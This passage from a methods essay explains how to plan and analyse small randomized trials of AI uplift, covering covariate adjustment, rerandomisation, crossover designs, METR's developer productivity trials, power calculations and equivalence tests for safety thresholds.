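Skill with AI has the opposite problem from education, because it matters only in the AI arm. Suppose a test of this skill has a correlation of 0.5 with results in the AI arm and none with results in the control arm. By Lin's formulas, adjusting for the test in a trial with equal arms removes only about 6 percent of the variance, compared with 25 percent if it predicted results equally well in both arms. In a trial with 20 people, having to estimate the relation between the test and the results adds back about as much variance as the adjustment removes.

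Researchers should measure covariates before assignment. A test given at the end, like the reasoning test in the trial by Hong and colleagues, misses participants who have dropped out. Adjusting for its results can also bias the comparison if the AI affects what it measures. For example, adjusting for how confident people feel after using the AI would remove any part of its effect that works through confidence.

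### The cost of extra covariates

Each covariate brings another relation that researchers have to estimate from the same few people, and errors in these estimates add to the error in the result. The table shows how much covariates that predict nothing increase the variance in a trial with two equal arms, if their values follow a bell curve:

| Useless covariates | 20 people in total | 40 people in total |
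|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 21% | 9% |
| 5 | 42% | 16% |
| 10 | 143% | 37% |

A covariate needs an r of at least 0.24 with the outcome to be worth including in a trial of 20 people, and at least 0.16 in a trial of 40. In a trial of 20, adjusting for one test with an r of 0.7 reduces the variance by 46 percent. Adding four useless covariates shrinks that reduction to 28 percent.

*The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) recommends adjusting for a small number of key covariates, as European and American drug regulators do. Shao and colleagues found that more sophisticated machine-learning methods were generally less precise than ANCOVA in trials with up to 100 people.

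Yes-or-no outcomes need more care. In *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials*, Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues (2026) simulated trials with up to 150 people. Several methods that use logistic regression to predict everyone's chance of success under both conditions gave too many false positives in very small samples. More cautious versions controlled the false positives but had less power. The older Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares the arms within groups of similar people and combines the results, remained reliable, so it is a safer choice than regression for a pass-or-fail outcome with 20 to 40 people.

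### Freedman's objection and Lin's reply

ANCOVA usually assumes that the outcome depends linearly on the baseline test score, with the same slope in both arms. Freedman objected in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* (2008) and a companion paper that random assignment doesn't make these assumptions true. He showed that if they are false, adjustment can make an estimate less precise even in a large trial, and the usual standard error formula can be wrong. In a small trial, the adjusted estimate can also be slightly biased.

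The assumption of equal slopes is questionable in uplift trials. If the AI helps weak participants most, baseline ability matters less in the AI arm, so the slope there is flatter.

Lin accepted Freedman's mathematics but showed that the problems are small or easy to fix in large samples. If researchers estimate a separate slope for each arm, adjustment can't reduce precision in a large trial. The "sandwich" formula for the standard error remains valid even when the true relationship isn't a straight line.

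With two equal arms, even the usual single slope is safe in large samples, because its errors in the two arms cancel out. In Lin's example, the slope is 10 in the first arm and 2 in the second, so a single slope comes out at 6. If the first arm's baseline mean is one point below the overall mean and the second's is one point above, the right correction raises the first arm's result by 10 and lowers the second's by 2. The single slope moves each by 6. Both change the difference between the arms by 12. But if the first arm has nine times as many people as the second, and its baseline mean is still one point below the overall mean, the second arm's is nine points above. The right correction is then 28, while the single slope, now 9.2, gives 92.

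Lin's conditions are fairly reassuring for most two-arm trials. With one covariate, a single slope can be worse than no adjustment only if more than three quarters of the people are in one arm, or if the covariate is more closely related to the AI's effect than to the scores. Anthropic's comparison of six control participants with twelve users of Claude Mythos Preview doesn't meet the first condition, because only two thirds of the people are in the larger arm. A test of AI skill could meet the second, which is a reason to keep the arms equal when adjusting for such a test. In trials with three arms, such as Anthropic's planning trial, a single slope can be worse than no adjustment even when the arms are equal.

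Lin's remedies are less useful with 10 people per arm. They assume that each arm is much larger than the number of covariates, and the sandwich estimator tends to underestimate standard errors in small samples. Separate slopes can also reduce precision, as Shao and colleagues sometimes found in their smaller trials. A single slope for one strong covariate is therefore the better choice with two equal arms of 10 to 20 people each. The bias that Freedman identified is rarely a reason to avoid it. In Lin's Canadian data, the estimated bias was 0.0002 grade points, compared with a standard error of 0.146.

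### Why the choice must come first

Lin agreed with Freedman that researchers should present the unadjusted result first, because readers can see that it wasn't picked from many possible analyses. With five candidate covariates, there are 32 ways to choose which to include.

In the invented trial, adjustment lowers the p-value from about 0.2 to 0.03, so researchers could be tempted to search for an analysis that gives a significant result. If the AI had no effect and they always reported whichever of these two analyses gave the lower p-value, they would find a significant effect about 8 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. With more covariates to choose from, the false positive rate would rise further.

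Choosing covariates because the arms turned out to differ on them has a similar problem. Morgan and Rubin (2012) calculate in *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* that, with ten unrelated traits, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will differ significantly between the arms. Researchers should instead choose covariates they expect to predict the outcome, and register the exact test, its scoring, the regression model and a rule for missing scores before they see any results.

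Researchers can legitimately search for covariates to adjust for if their analysis accounts for the search. In a randomisation test, for example, they can repeat the whole selection procedure for every reshuffled assignment. But *Flexible covariate-adjusted exact tests of randomized treatment effects* (2013), which was motivated by a trial with 15 communities per arm, found that adjustment stopped increasing power when samples were extremely small and the procedure selected covariates liberally.

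### Balancing the arms at assignment

Researchers can also use baseline scores to make the arms similar before the trial starts. The simplest way is to stratify, which means dividing people into groups of similar ability and randomising within each group. With 20 people, researchers could rank everyone by test score, form five groups of four, and randomly assign two people from each group to the AI arm. This removes about 90 percent of the variation that the test can explain, compared with 64 percent if people are only split into a stronger and a weaker half. If the correlation between test scores and trial outcomes (r) is 0.7, using five groups reduces the variance of the result by 44 percent, and using two halves reduces it by 31 percent.

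Matched pairs take this further. The researchers pair the two highest scorers, then the next two, and so on, and toss a coin within each pair to decide who gets the AI. With 20 people, they then analyse the ten differences between partners. Ten differences give a less certain estimate of the SD, so the 95 percent interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction instead of 2.10. Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if r is above about 0.37. If one person drops out, the paired analysis also loses the partner's result, which is a serious drawback in a trial that lasts for weeks.

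Strata and pairs become awkward when there are several baseline measures. Morgan and Rubin formalised a more flexible method called rerandomisation:

1. Measure everyone's baseline traits.
2. Decide how much the arms may differ.
3. Assign people at random.
4. If the arms differ too much, discard the assignment and draw again.
5. Run the trial with the first acceptable assignment.
6. Analyse the results with a randomisation test that uses only acceptable assignments.

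For step 2, they recommend the Mahalanobis distance, which combines the differences between the groups' baseline means into one number, allowing for how much each covariate varies and how the covariates are correlated. If researchers accept only the best-balanced 10 percent of assignments, they remove over 99 percent of the chance variation in the difference between groups with one covariate, 89 percent with three and 62 percent with ten. Multiplying this percentage by the share of the outcome's variance that the covariates explain gives the percentage reduction in the variance of the estimated effect.

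Strict rerandomisation can leave a small trial with too few acceptable assignments. Morgan and Rubin advise keeping at least about 1,000 for the final test. With two arms of ten, accepting 1 percent of the 184,756 possible assignments leaves about 1,850, but accepting 0.1 percent, another common choice, leaves only 185. With two arms of six, there are only 924 possible assignments before any are rejected. Rerandomisation can also bias the estimate when the arms are unequal in size. A trial with six control participants and twelve AI users can avoid this by balancing three groups of six and then merging two.

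All these methods except simple stratification require researchers to test everyone before they assign anyone, which is impossible if people join over several months.

### What balance adds to adjustment

Balancing the arms adds little precision if the researchers also adjust for the same covariates. Ribeiro Junior and Branson (2025) explain in *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* that it adds none in large samples. In their simulations, rerandomisation made estimates from a complex machine-learning method more precise, especially in smaller samples, but hardly improved ordinary linear adjustment for the same covariates. Their smallest simulated trial had 100 people.

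Rerandomisation helps more with 20 people, because balance avoids most of the loss of precision from estimating slopes. It would lower the SE of the adjusted estimate by about 9 percent with three covariates and by 3 percent with one. Ribeiro Junior and Branson also point out a benefit that doesn't depend on precision. When the arms are well balanced, different ways of adjusting give similar answers, so researchers have less to gain from searching for a favourable one.

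The analysis has to account for how the researchers assigned people to the arms. If they balance the arms on a test with an r of 0.7, the true SE in the invented trial falls from 9.3 to 6.7 points. But a plain comparison of means would still give an SE of about 9.5, because it doesn't account for the balancing. The power to detect an effect of 12 points would then fall from 23 percent to roughly 15 percent. If the researchers also include the test score in the analysis, power rises to nearly 40 percent. Adjustment without balancing gives almost the same power, so a researcher who can do only one should adjust.

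In a randomisation test, researchers have to reshuffle people the same way they assigned them, whether within strata, within pairs or among the assignments that rerandomisation would have accepted. Morgan and Rubin recommend stratifying on the most important traits and then rerandomising to balance the rest. In an AI trial, skill with AI is a good trait to stratify on, because doing so prevents an unlucky split without researchers having to estimate a slope.

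### Recruiting similar people

Some researchers reduce variation by recruiting people who are alike. Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners sometimes filter recruits by skill with AI. If ρ is 0.5 and a narrower pool halves the SD of underlying ability, the variance of a single score falls by 37.5 percent.

Adjusting for a baseline test can reduce variance as much as narrow recruitment does, without excluding anyone. Suppose researchers test 40 people and admit only the 20 with the middle scores. If test scores correlate with trial results at r = 0.7, this reduces the variance by 42 percent. Adjusting for the same test among 20 unselected people reduces it by 46 percent, and doing both is no better than adjusting alone. Narrow recruitment is therefore useful mainly for differences that researchers can't measure, or for avoiding a few extreme results.

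Narrowing the pool of participants also changes whose uplift the trial measures. If an AI system adds 20 points for beginners and 4 for specialists, a trial of specialists may estimate the 4 points precisely and still be misleading about beginners. Narrowing the pool makes sense when the decision concerns the people in it. A company that wants to know whether a model helps people with basic technical training should recruit them and leave out specialists, even if this doesn't reduce the variance.

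### Training everyone to use AI

Training participants before the trial can reduce differences in how much the AI helps them, but it hardly improves precision. Suppose each arm has ten people who do one task each, scores without AI have an SD of 20 points, and the benefit of AI varies between people with an SD of 10 points. If training halves the SD of the benefit, the SE falls only from 9.5 to 9.1 points.

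Training may influence the size of the effect more than the noise. If it raises the average benefit from 12 to 16 points, the trial's power increases from about 22 to 38 percent, mostly because the effect is larger. But 16 points is the uplift for trained users, so the trial no longer measures what untrained users would gain.

A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that safety studies often confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. Which of these matters depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. Training participants brings a trial closer to measuring the second, though a few hours of training can't replace years of practice.

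Giving both arms the same training course, as Hong and colleagues did, keeps the comparison fair because both receive any general benefit of the course. Researchers can also hold the course before assigning participants to arms, end it with a short exercise in using AI, and stratify the assignment by the results.

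## Can each person be tested both with and without AI?

A baseline test imperfectly predicts how well someone would do without AI. In a crossover design, researchers measure each person's performance both with and without AI, usually on different tasks, and take the difference. The person's lasting strengths and weaknesses affect both results equally, so they cancel out. This only works if using AI on one task doesn't change how the person does on the next task without it.

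### How much precision a crossover adds

If a parallel trial splits N people into two equal arms and gives each person one task, the difference between the arms' mean results has a variance of 4σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a single result.

In a crossover, each person does one task with AI and one without. The two results then differ only through the AI and her luck on each task. Luck has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ² on each task, where ρ is the share of variance that lies between people. Her difference therefore has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the average difference over N people has a variance of

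2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

Dividing this by 4σ²/N gives (1 − ρ)/2. If ρ is 0.7, the ratio is 0.15, so a crossover with 20 people is as precise as a parallel trial with 133.

| ρ | Variance relative to a parallel trial with one task each | Parallel trial that matches 20 people | Variance relative to a parallel trial with two tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 40 people | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 50 people | 0.67 |
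| 0.5 | 0.25 | 80 people | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 133 people | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 400 people | 0.05 |

Part of the crossover's gain comes from giving everyone a second task. In the last column, people in the parallel trial also do two tasks, which removes this advantage. The crossover then needs as many people as the parallel trial if people don't differ, but only a third as many if ρ is 0.5.

With 20 people, a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two scores, the standard error of the AI's estimated effect is 8.9 points in a parallel trial and 4.5 in a crossover. The smallest effect that the trial can reliably detect falls from 26 points to 13. Using one of the two tasks as a baseline test in a parallel trial would reduce the variance of the estimate much less, to three times that of the crossover.

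### These people or people like them

The calculation so far assumes that the AI helps everyone equally. If it doesn't, the uncertainty depends on whom the conclusion is about.

Suppose researchers could measure exactly how much time AI saves each of five people, and the savings were 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent. Their average saving would be exactly 50 percent. But as an estimate of the average for people like them, 50 percent would have a 95 percent interval from about 30 to 70 percent, because another five people would have had different savings.

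If the AI's effect varies between people with a variance of σ_r², and each person does k tasks in each condition, the variance of the average effect is

- for these people: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/(kN)
- for people like them: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/(kN) + σ_r²/N

Adding tasks shrinks only the first term, as in a parallel trial. The table shows the SE in points for 20 people, assuming an SD of 20, a ρ of 0.5 and gains with an SD of 10. Each person does the same total number of tasks in the parallel trial as in the crossover.

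| Tasks per person in each condition | Crossover, these 20 people | Crossover, people like them | Parallel trial, people like them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.2 | 7.1 |

A crossover can also measure individual gains, which a parallel trial can't, if people do several tasks in each condition. With one task in each, the differences between people's two results would have an SD of 22 points in this example, compared with 20 if everyone gained the same amount. Twenty people would be too few to tell these apart. With eight tasks in each condition, the SDs would be 12 and 7, a clear difference.

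### Matching tasks and balancing order

Nobody can do the same task twice as if it were new, so a crossover needs at least two tasks. If everyone did an easy task with AI and a hard one without it, the difference in difficulty would look like an effect of the AI. To prevent this, half of the participants use the AI on the first task and the other half use it on the second. Sackman and colleagues used this kind of design in 1968, having each programmer debug one program online and the other offline.

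Swapping the tasks cancels a difference in average difficulty, but it doesn't prevent floor and ceiling effects. Researchers therefore need tasks of known and similar difficulty, and they usually have to try them out on other people first.

The order needs balancing too, because people get better with practice or worse as they tire. If everyone scores 6 points higher on the second task and half the participants start with the AI, the gain raises the average score in both conditions equally.

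### Knowledge cannot be withdrawn

Balancing the order doesn't help if the first condition changes what people can do in the second. This is called carryover. In the following example, the AI adds 12 points while people use it, and what they learn from it adds 8 points when they later work without it.

| Group | First task | Second task | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 52 (with AI) | 48 (without) | 4 |
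| AI second | 40 (without) | 52 (with AI) | 12 |

The average difference is 8 points, although the AI adds 12. In general, the estimate is too low by half of the carryover. If people kept everything the AI had taught them, the crossover would measure only half of the true effect. Carryover can also make the AI look more useful than it is. Becker and colleagues, whose trial of programmers comes next, point out that developers who rely on AI may lose some of their skill at working without it.

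A test for carryover can easily miss it in a small trial, so researchers can't safely ignore carryover when the test finds none. The natural test compares the two groups' total scores, which are 100 and 92 in the example. But this compares different people, so it has all the noise that the crossover was meant to remove. With ten people in each group, an SD of 20 and a ρ of 0.5, the difference in totals has an SE of 15.5 points, about twice the carryover in the example. The first tasks alone give an unbiased estimate of 12, but using only those turns the trial back into a parallel one.

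A novice who has learned cell culture with an AI's help can't unlearn it before the second half of a trial, whereas doctors in a drug trial can wait for the first drug to leave the patient's body. A laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues therefore needs separate groups with and without AI. Ten participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues did alternate between AI and no AI. Any biology they learned from the models would have raised their scores without AI, so this effect is more likely to have made the reported uplift too low than too high.

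Carryover is a smaller problem when the AI only speeds up work that people already know how to do. If a programmer has maintained a project for years, an hour with an AI assistant teaches her little that would help her fix the next bug faster without it. Crossover trials are therefore better suited to measuring productivity than to measuring whether AI gives people a new ability, which is what many safety trials measure.

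### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Researchers can extend the crossover by randomly assigning each task a person does to be done with or without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that used this design, known as task-level randomisation. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average.

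The developers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After they made these forecasts, the simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. AI was allowed on 136 of the completed tasks and not allowed on the other 110. When it was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working times and usually recorded their screens.

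Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, and METR (2026) later gave the 95 percent interval as 2 to 39 percent. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24 percent of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

To get the 19 percent, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

where AI is 1 if the task allowed it and 0 if not, and the forecast is the developer's own estimate of the time without AI. The ratio of times with and without AI is then the exponential of β. The forecasts were a good measure of difficulty, with a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times on tasks without AI. They also captured most of the differences between developers, since adding a separate term for each developer explained little more.

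Without this adjustment, the tasks that allowed AI took 34 percent longer on average, so the adjustment changed the estimate by 15 percentage points even with 246 tasks. Becker and colleagues attribute the change to chance, because the coin flips put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106. Those forecasts differ by only 9 percent, so the logarithms probably explain part of the change too, by giving less weight to a few very long tasks.

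### Did AI slow down every developer?

Becker and colleagues estimate that 12 of the 16 developers (75 percent) were slower with AI, but the trial provides almost no evidence about which developers AI helped. Each developer completed only about 15 tasks on average, and the published interval implies that an estimate from 15 tasks has a standard error of about 0.32 on the log scale. A 95 percent interval for one developer therefore extends by a factor of nearly two in each direction. Even if AI had slowed all 16 developers by exactly 19 percent, about 11 would appear slower with AI and five would appear faster.

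An analysis by experience with Cursor went wrong for the same reason. Only one developer seemed to have used it for more than 50 hours, and he was about 25 percent faster with AI, which suggested that Cursor takes a long time to master. After Becker and colleagues put the paper online, a second developer told them that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including his tasks reduced the estimated speedup for developers with more than 50 hours of experience from about 25 percent to roughly zero.

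The main result is most secure for these 16 developers on tasks like theirs. Becker and colleagues' default confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the tasks but not in which developers took part. They explain that this suits a trial that assigned tasks at random but didn't recruit developers that way. Some of the other methods they tried, which allow for different developers, gave similar intervals, while one that resampled developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval.

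How much the interval should widen depends on how much the effect really varies between developers. If it varied with an SD of about 20 percent, and each developer did the same number of tasks, the interval for developers like these would run from about 2 percent faster to 45 percent slower, so it would no longer exclude zero. A slowdown would still be the most likely result, but 16 people are too few to safely conclude that it applies to a wider group.

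No interval accounts for how the 16 developers came to take part. Becker and colleagues contacted developers through their own networks, online communities and the pages of popular projects. Fifty-one people filled in a survey of interest, and the researchers narrowed these down to about 20 with enough experience of their project. Developers who depend on AI had a reason to stay away, since they would have to do about half their tasks without it. One participant said afterwards that he was unlikely to join a future round for this reason.

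An earlier trial with 96 Google engineers gave the opposite result to METR's. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated that AI features shortened the time spent on a task by about 21 percent, but called their confidence interval large. That is unsurprising, even with six times as many people as in METR's trial, if each person contributed only one task time. Both results could be right, because the Google engineers all worked on the same assigned task, whereas METR's developers worked on code that many of them knew better than any AI system could.

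### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. The design was the same, except that METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
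| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither estimate from the follow-up is statistically significant by itself. The change from +19 to −18 percent is about 2.3 standard errors if the errors in the two estimates are independent, so it is probably not just due to chance variation in the tasks. But only ten of the 16 developers came back, and the AI, the pay and the choice of tasks had all changed. The difference between returning and new developers is only one standard error, so it is no evidence that experience with the first trial or with AI mattered.

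METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become less willing to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

The coin toss can't correct for this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10 percent of the time on seven and 60 percent on the other three. The average saving is 25 percent. If she holds back the three tasks where AI helps most, the trial will correctly estimate a saving of 10 percent on the remaining seven, and adding more developers who do the same won't change that estimate. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speedup.

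Leaving tasks unfinished after the coin toss causes a different problem, because it makes the comparison unfair even for the tasks that developers submitted. Some people were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If developers give up on the hardest tasks when AI is forbidden, the remaining tasks without AI are easier, and AI looks less useful than it is. This problem was small in the 2025 trial. Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who completed all of their tasks were still 21 percent slower with AI.

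A reanalysis supports METR's view of which tasks are missing from the data. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates a speedup of 6 percent over all tasks, but 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit. In the first trial too, AI didn't slow developers down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings. Developers seem to know roughly where AI helps them most, even though they overestimate how much. If so, the tasks they hold back are likely to be the ones AI would speed up most.

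TFD also estimates a 25 percent speedup for the developer who benefited most. Luck alone would make raw estimates from about 14 tasks per person vary much more than this, so the figure presumably comes from a model that pulls extreme individual results towards the average. It is not a reliable upper limit on how much any developer gains, especially since the keenest users of AI were the least likely to take part.

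Two other changes make time a worse measure than it was in early 2025. Developers now sometimes run several AI agents at once, or work on something else while an agent is busy, so they can't say exactly how long one task took. Some also choose different tasks or write more documentation and tests when they have AI. A trial that counts hours on a fixed list of tasks doesn't measure the value of such changes.

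### Changing the design

METR is considering several other designs, each of which solves one of these problems but has a drawback. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. Giving all developers the same tasks would stop them from picking their own, but would lose the original trial's main strength, that they did their own real work.

Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person either always has AI or never does. Then nobody can hold back a task because it might be assigned to be done without AI. But a developer who dislikes doing half of her work without AI will dislike doing all of it that way even more, so METR expects more people to refuse to take part.

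Randomising developers also lowers the trial's power. With k tasks per person and an equal effect on everyone, it multiplies the variance by

(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ)

Developers in the follow-up averaged about 14 tasks each. At that average, the variance would be 2.6 times as large if ρ were 0.1 and 15 times as large if ρ were 0.5. The lower value is more realistic for METR because developers' forecasts already account for most of the differences between them, but METR would still need two to three times as many people.

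Asking people is easier than running a trial. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been about their speed. METR has tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains, and these estimates can't replace a measurement. But the reported gains may help explain why a trial that takes AI away is becoming harder to run.

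### Five people and twenty papers

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* applies the crossover idea to an even smaller group, five people who tried to reproduce results from 20 papers. Each person attempted ten papers in machine learning and social science, five by hand and five with an AI agent, for a total of 50 sessions. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one by hand and at least one with the agent.

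This arrangement lets the researchers separate the effects of the person, the paper and the AI on the time taken. Their regression compares sessions by the same person and adjusts for the difficulty of each paper. People also worked in a random order, so that practice wouldn't favour one condition, and nobody attempted a paper they had seen while selecting papers for the study.

Sessions by hand took 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. On the log scale, the estimate is 0.75 with an SE of 0.092. The 95 percent interval is 1.6 to 2.75, and even the lower end is a substantial time saving. The researchers grouped the sessions by person when they calculated the SE, so it is based on only five people. The small-sample correction they used implies a multiplier of about 2.9. The 1.96 usually used for a large trial would give a narrower interval, from about 1.8 to 2.5.

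The estimate is probably too low for these five people. The researchers stopped every session after three hours, and five of the 25 sessions by hand reached this limit, while none with the agent did. If those five sessions would each have taken six hours without the limit, the ratio would be about 2.4 instead of 2.11. The limit also hides some of the variation in how long people take by hand, which may make the interval too narrow.

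Grouping by person treats the five as a sample of people, which is the opposite of METR's default choice. The interval is therefore a more ambitious estimate, covering other people like these working on the same 20 papers. It doesn't fully cover other papers, because the agent may help more with some than with others. The researchers also limited the choice to papers with available data, code in Python or R, and an expected computing time under 45 minutes. The machine learning papers had all won awards, so their code may have been better documented than most.

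Which people the estimate applies to matters more here than the width of the interval. All five participants had a master's degree in data science and experience of reproducing results. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work once the person had started it. The time with the agent must therefore depend mostly on the agent and the paper, whereas the time by hand depends on the person. Someone who takes twice as long by hand as these five would have a ratio of about 4, and an expert who is twice as fast would gain almost nothing. The study measured time but not whether the results were correct, so it can't show whether a less experienced person would notice when the agent had gone wrong.

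The same difficulty affects trials that inform safety decisions, because the people of concern are never the participants. According to Paskov and colleagues, most of the trials they discussed recruited whoever the researchers could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct outreach. A correct interval for "people like them" then describes other people the same researchers might have recruited in the same way. Researchers still have to judge separately whether a would-be attacker resembles those people, even if they add more tasks or use a crossover.

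## How should a small trial be planned, reported and combined with others?

Researchers who can recruit only 40 people should calculate what a trial of that size could detect before they decide to run it. Suppose they use a test marked out of 100, and scores within an arm have an SD of 15 points. A baseline test correlates with those scores at r = 0.6, and ρ, the correlation between one person's scores on different tasks, is also 0.6. The minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 times the SE of the estimated effect, so the researchers need the SE for each design they are considering:

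| Design | Standard error, in points | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, 20 people per arm, one task each | 15 × √(2/20) = 4.7 | 13 points |
| The same, adjusted for the baseline test | 4.7 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 3.8 | 11 points |
| Crossover, one task in each condition | 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)/40) = 2.1 | 6 points |

(Having to estimate the SD from only 40 people raises these effects by 3 or 4 percent.)

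The crossover can detect an effect of 6 points only if the AI helps everyone equally and nobody learns anything from it. If people's gains have an SD of 10 points, the detectable effect rises to about 7 points. If people who use the AI first also score 8 points higher when they later work without it, because of what they learned, the estimate will be 4 points too low on average, so the true effect would have to be about 11 points to be detected. With the same variation in gains, the adjusted parallel trial can detect an effect of about 12 points, and its estimate isn't biased. The crossover is therefore a good choice only when researchers expect little carryover.

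The plan also depends heavily on the SD. Here are the detectable effects if the SD turns out to be 1.5 times as large:

| Design | SD of 15 | SD of 22.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 13 | 20 |
| Parallel, adjusted | 11 | 16 |
| Crossover | 6 | 9 |

The parallel trial would need 90 people to detect 13 points again, because the required sample size grows with the square of the SD. The last column assumes that r and ρ are still 0.6. If all the extra variation is luck, both correlations fall, and the detectable effect is 18 points with adjustment and 12 in the crossover. If all the extra variation comes from lasting differences between people, the crossover can still detect 6 points.

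### Simulations and pilots

These formulas leave out many problems that occur in real trials, such as participants dropping out, scoring close to 100 or finishing only half of their tasks. Researchers can allow for such problems by simulating the trial. A program creates 40 participants with the assumed differences in skill and response to AI, assigns them to arms, removes some as dropouts, generates scores and runs the planned analysis. After several thousand repetitions, the share of simulated trials with a significant result is the power. Running the same program with an AI that has no effect shows how often the analysis gives a false positive.

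A simulation can also include uncertainty about its assumptions. Suppose the parallel trial has 80 percent power to detect the AI's true effect if the SD is 15. If the SD is 22.5, the power is only about 45 percent. Researchers who think both values are equally likely have just over a 60 percent chance of a significant result.

The assumed SD often comes from a pilot, which is more likely to underestimate the SD than overestimate it. A variance estimated from ten people is right on average because a few very high estimates balance many slightly low ones. The estimate is too low 56 percent of the time with ten people and 59 percent of the time with five. A cautious planner can multiply the SD from a ten-person pilot by 1.3, which leaves only a 20 percent chance that the true SD is higher. This raises the number of people needed by about two thirds.

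Success rates from pilots are even less reliable. If two of ten people succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. A trial needs about 80 people per arm to detect an AI doubling the success rate from 20 to 40 percent, but about 430 per arm to detect a doubling from 5 to 10 percent. Hong and colleagues had this problem when far fewer people succeeded than their pilot simulations had suggested.

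A pilot's estimate of the AI's effect is also a bad basis for planning a trial, because researchers are more likely to go ahead when the pilot has overestimated the effect by chance. They should plan around the smallest effect that would change a decision. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing a threshold for practical importance before the analysis. Pilots are better for finding faults in the task, and several practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues recommended using them this way.

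### Showing that uplift is small enough

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no uplift, but they may be compatible with a dangerous amount as well. To rule that out, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose the largest uplift they would tolerate and test whether the true uplift is smaller. The model passes if the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval, which is about 1.7 standard errors above the estimate, lies below the limit. (A full equivalence test also checks that the AI doesn't make people much worse, which matters less for safety.)

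Suppose the limit is 12 points and the estimated uplift is 5 points in each of the three designs:

| Design | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided upper bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | −4.6 to 14.6 | 13.0 | Undecided |
| Parallel, adjusted | −2.7 to 12.7 | 11.4 | Below the limit, possibly zero |
| Crossover | 0.7 to 9.3 | 8.6 | Some uplift, but below the limit |

Researchers using a significance test would report "no significant uplift" for the first two designs, although only the second of these rules out an uplift of 12 points. They would report a significant uplift only for the crossover, which gives the strongest evidence that the uplift is tolerable.

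If the AI has no effect, the unadjusted parallel trial with 40 people has about an 80 percent chance of excluding an uplift of 12 points. If the true uplift is 5 points, the trial needs about 115 people to have the same chance. Researchers have to choose the limit, here 12 points, before the trial and base it on a judgment about harm, because afterwards they can always find a limit that the model passes.

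### Which mistake costs more?

The 5 percent convention mainly prevents false alarms, but in a safety trial, missing a danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. The table shows how often each mistake happens in the unadjusted parallel trial with 40 people when the AI adds either nothing or a dangerous 12 points.

| Rule | Restrict the model if the estimate exceeds | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
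|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.005 | 13.3 points | 61% | 0.3% |
| p < 0.05 | 9.3 points | 28% | 2.5% |
| Equivalence test with a limit of 12 | 4.2 points | 5% | 19% |

Changing the rule only exchanges one mistake for the other. To make both less common, researchers need more people or less noise.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. That is sensible for a paper claiming that AI makes people more productive, but a rule that restricted a model only when a trial met this threshold would miss an uplift of 12 points three times out of five. The guidelines also advise treating p-values as degrees of evidence instead of a pass mark, which would avoid using the threshold this way.

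A developer can also derive the rule from how bad each error would be. If failing to restrict a dangerous model is ten times as bad as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

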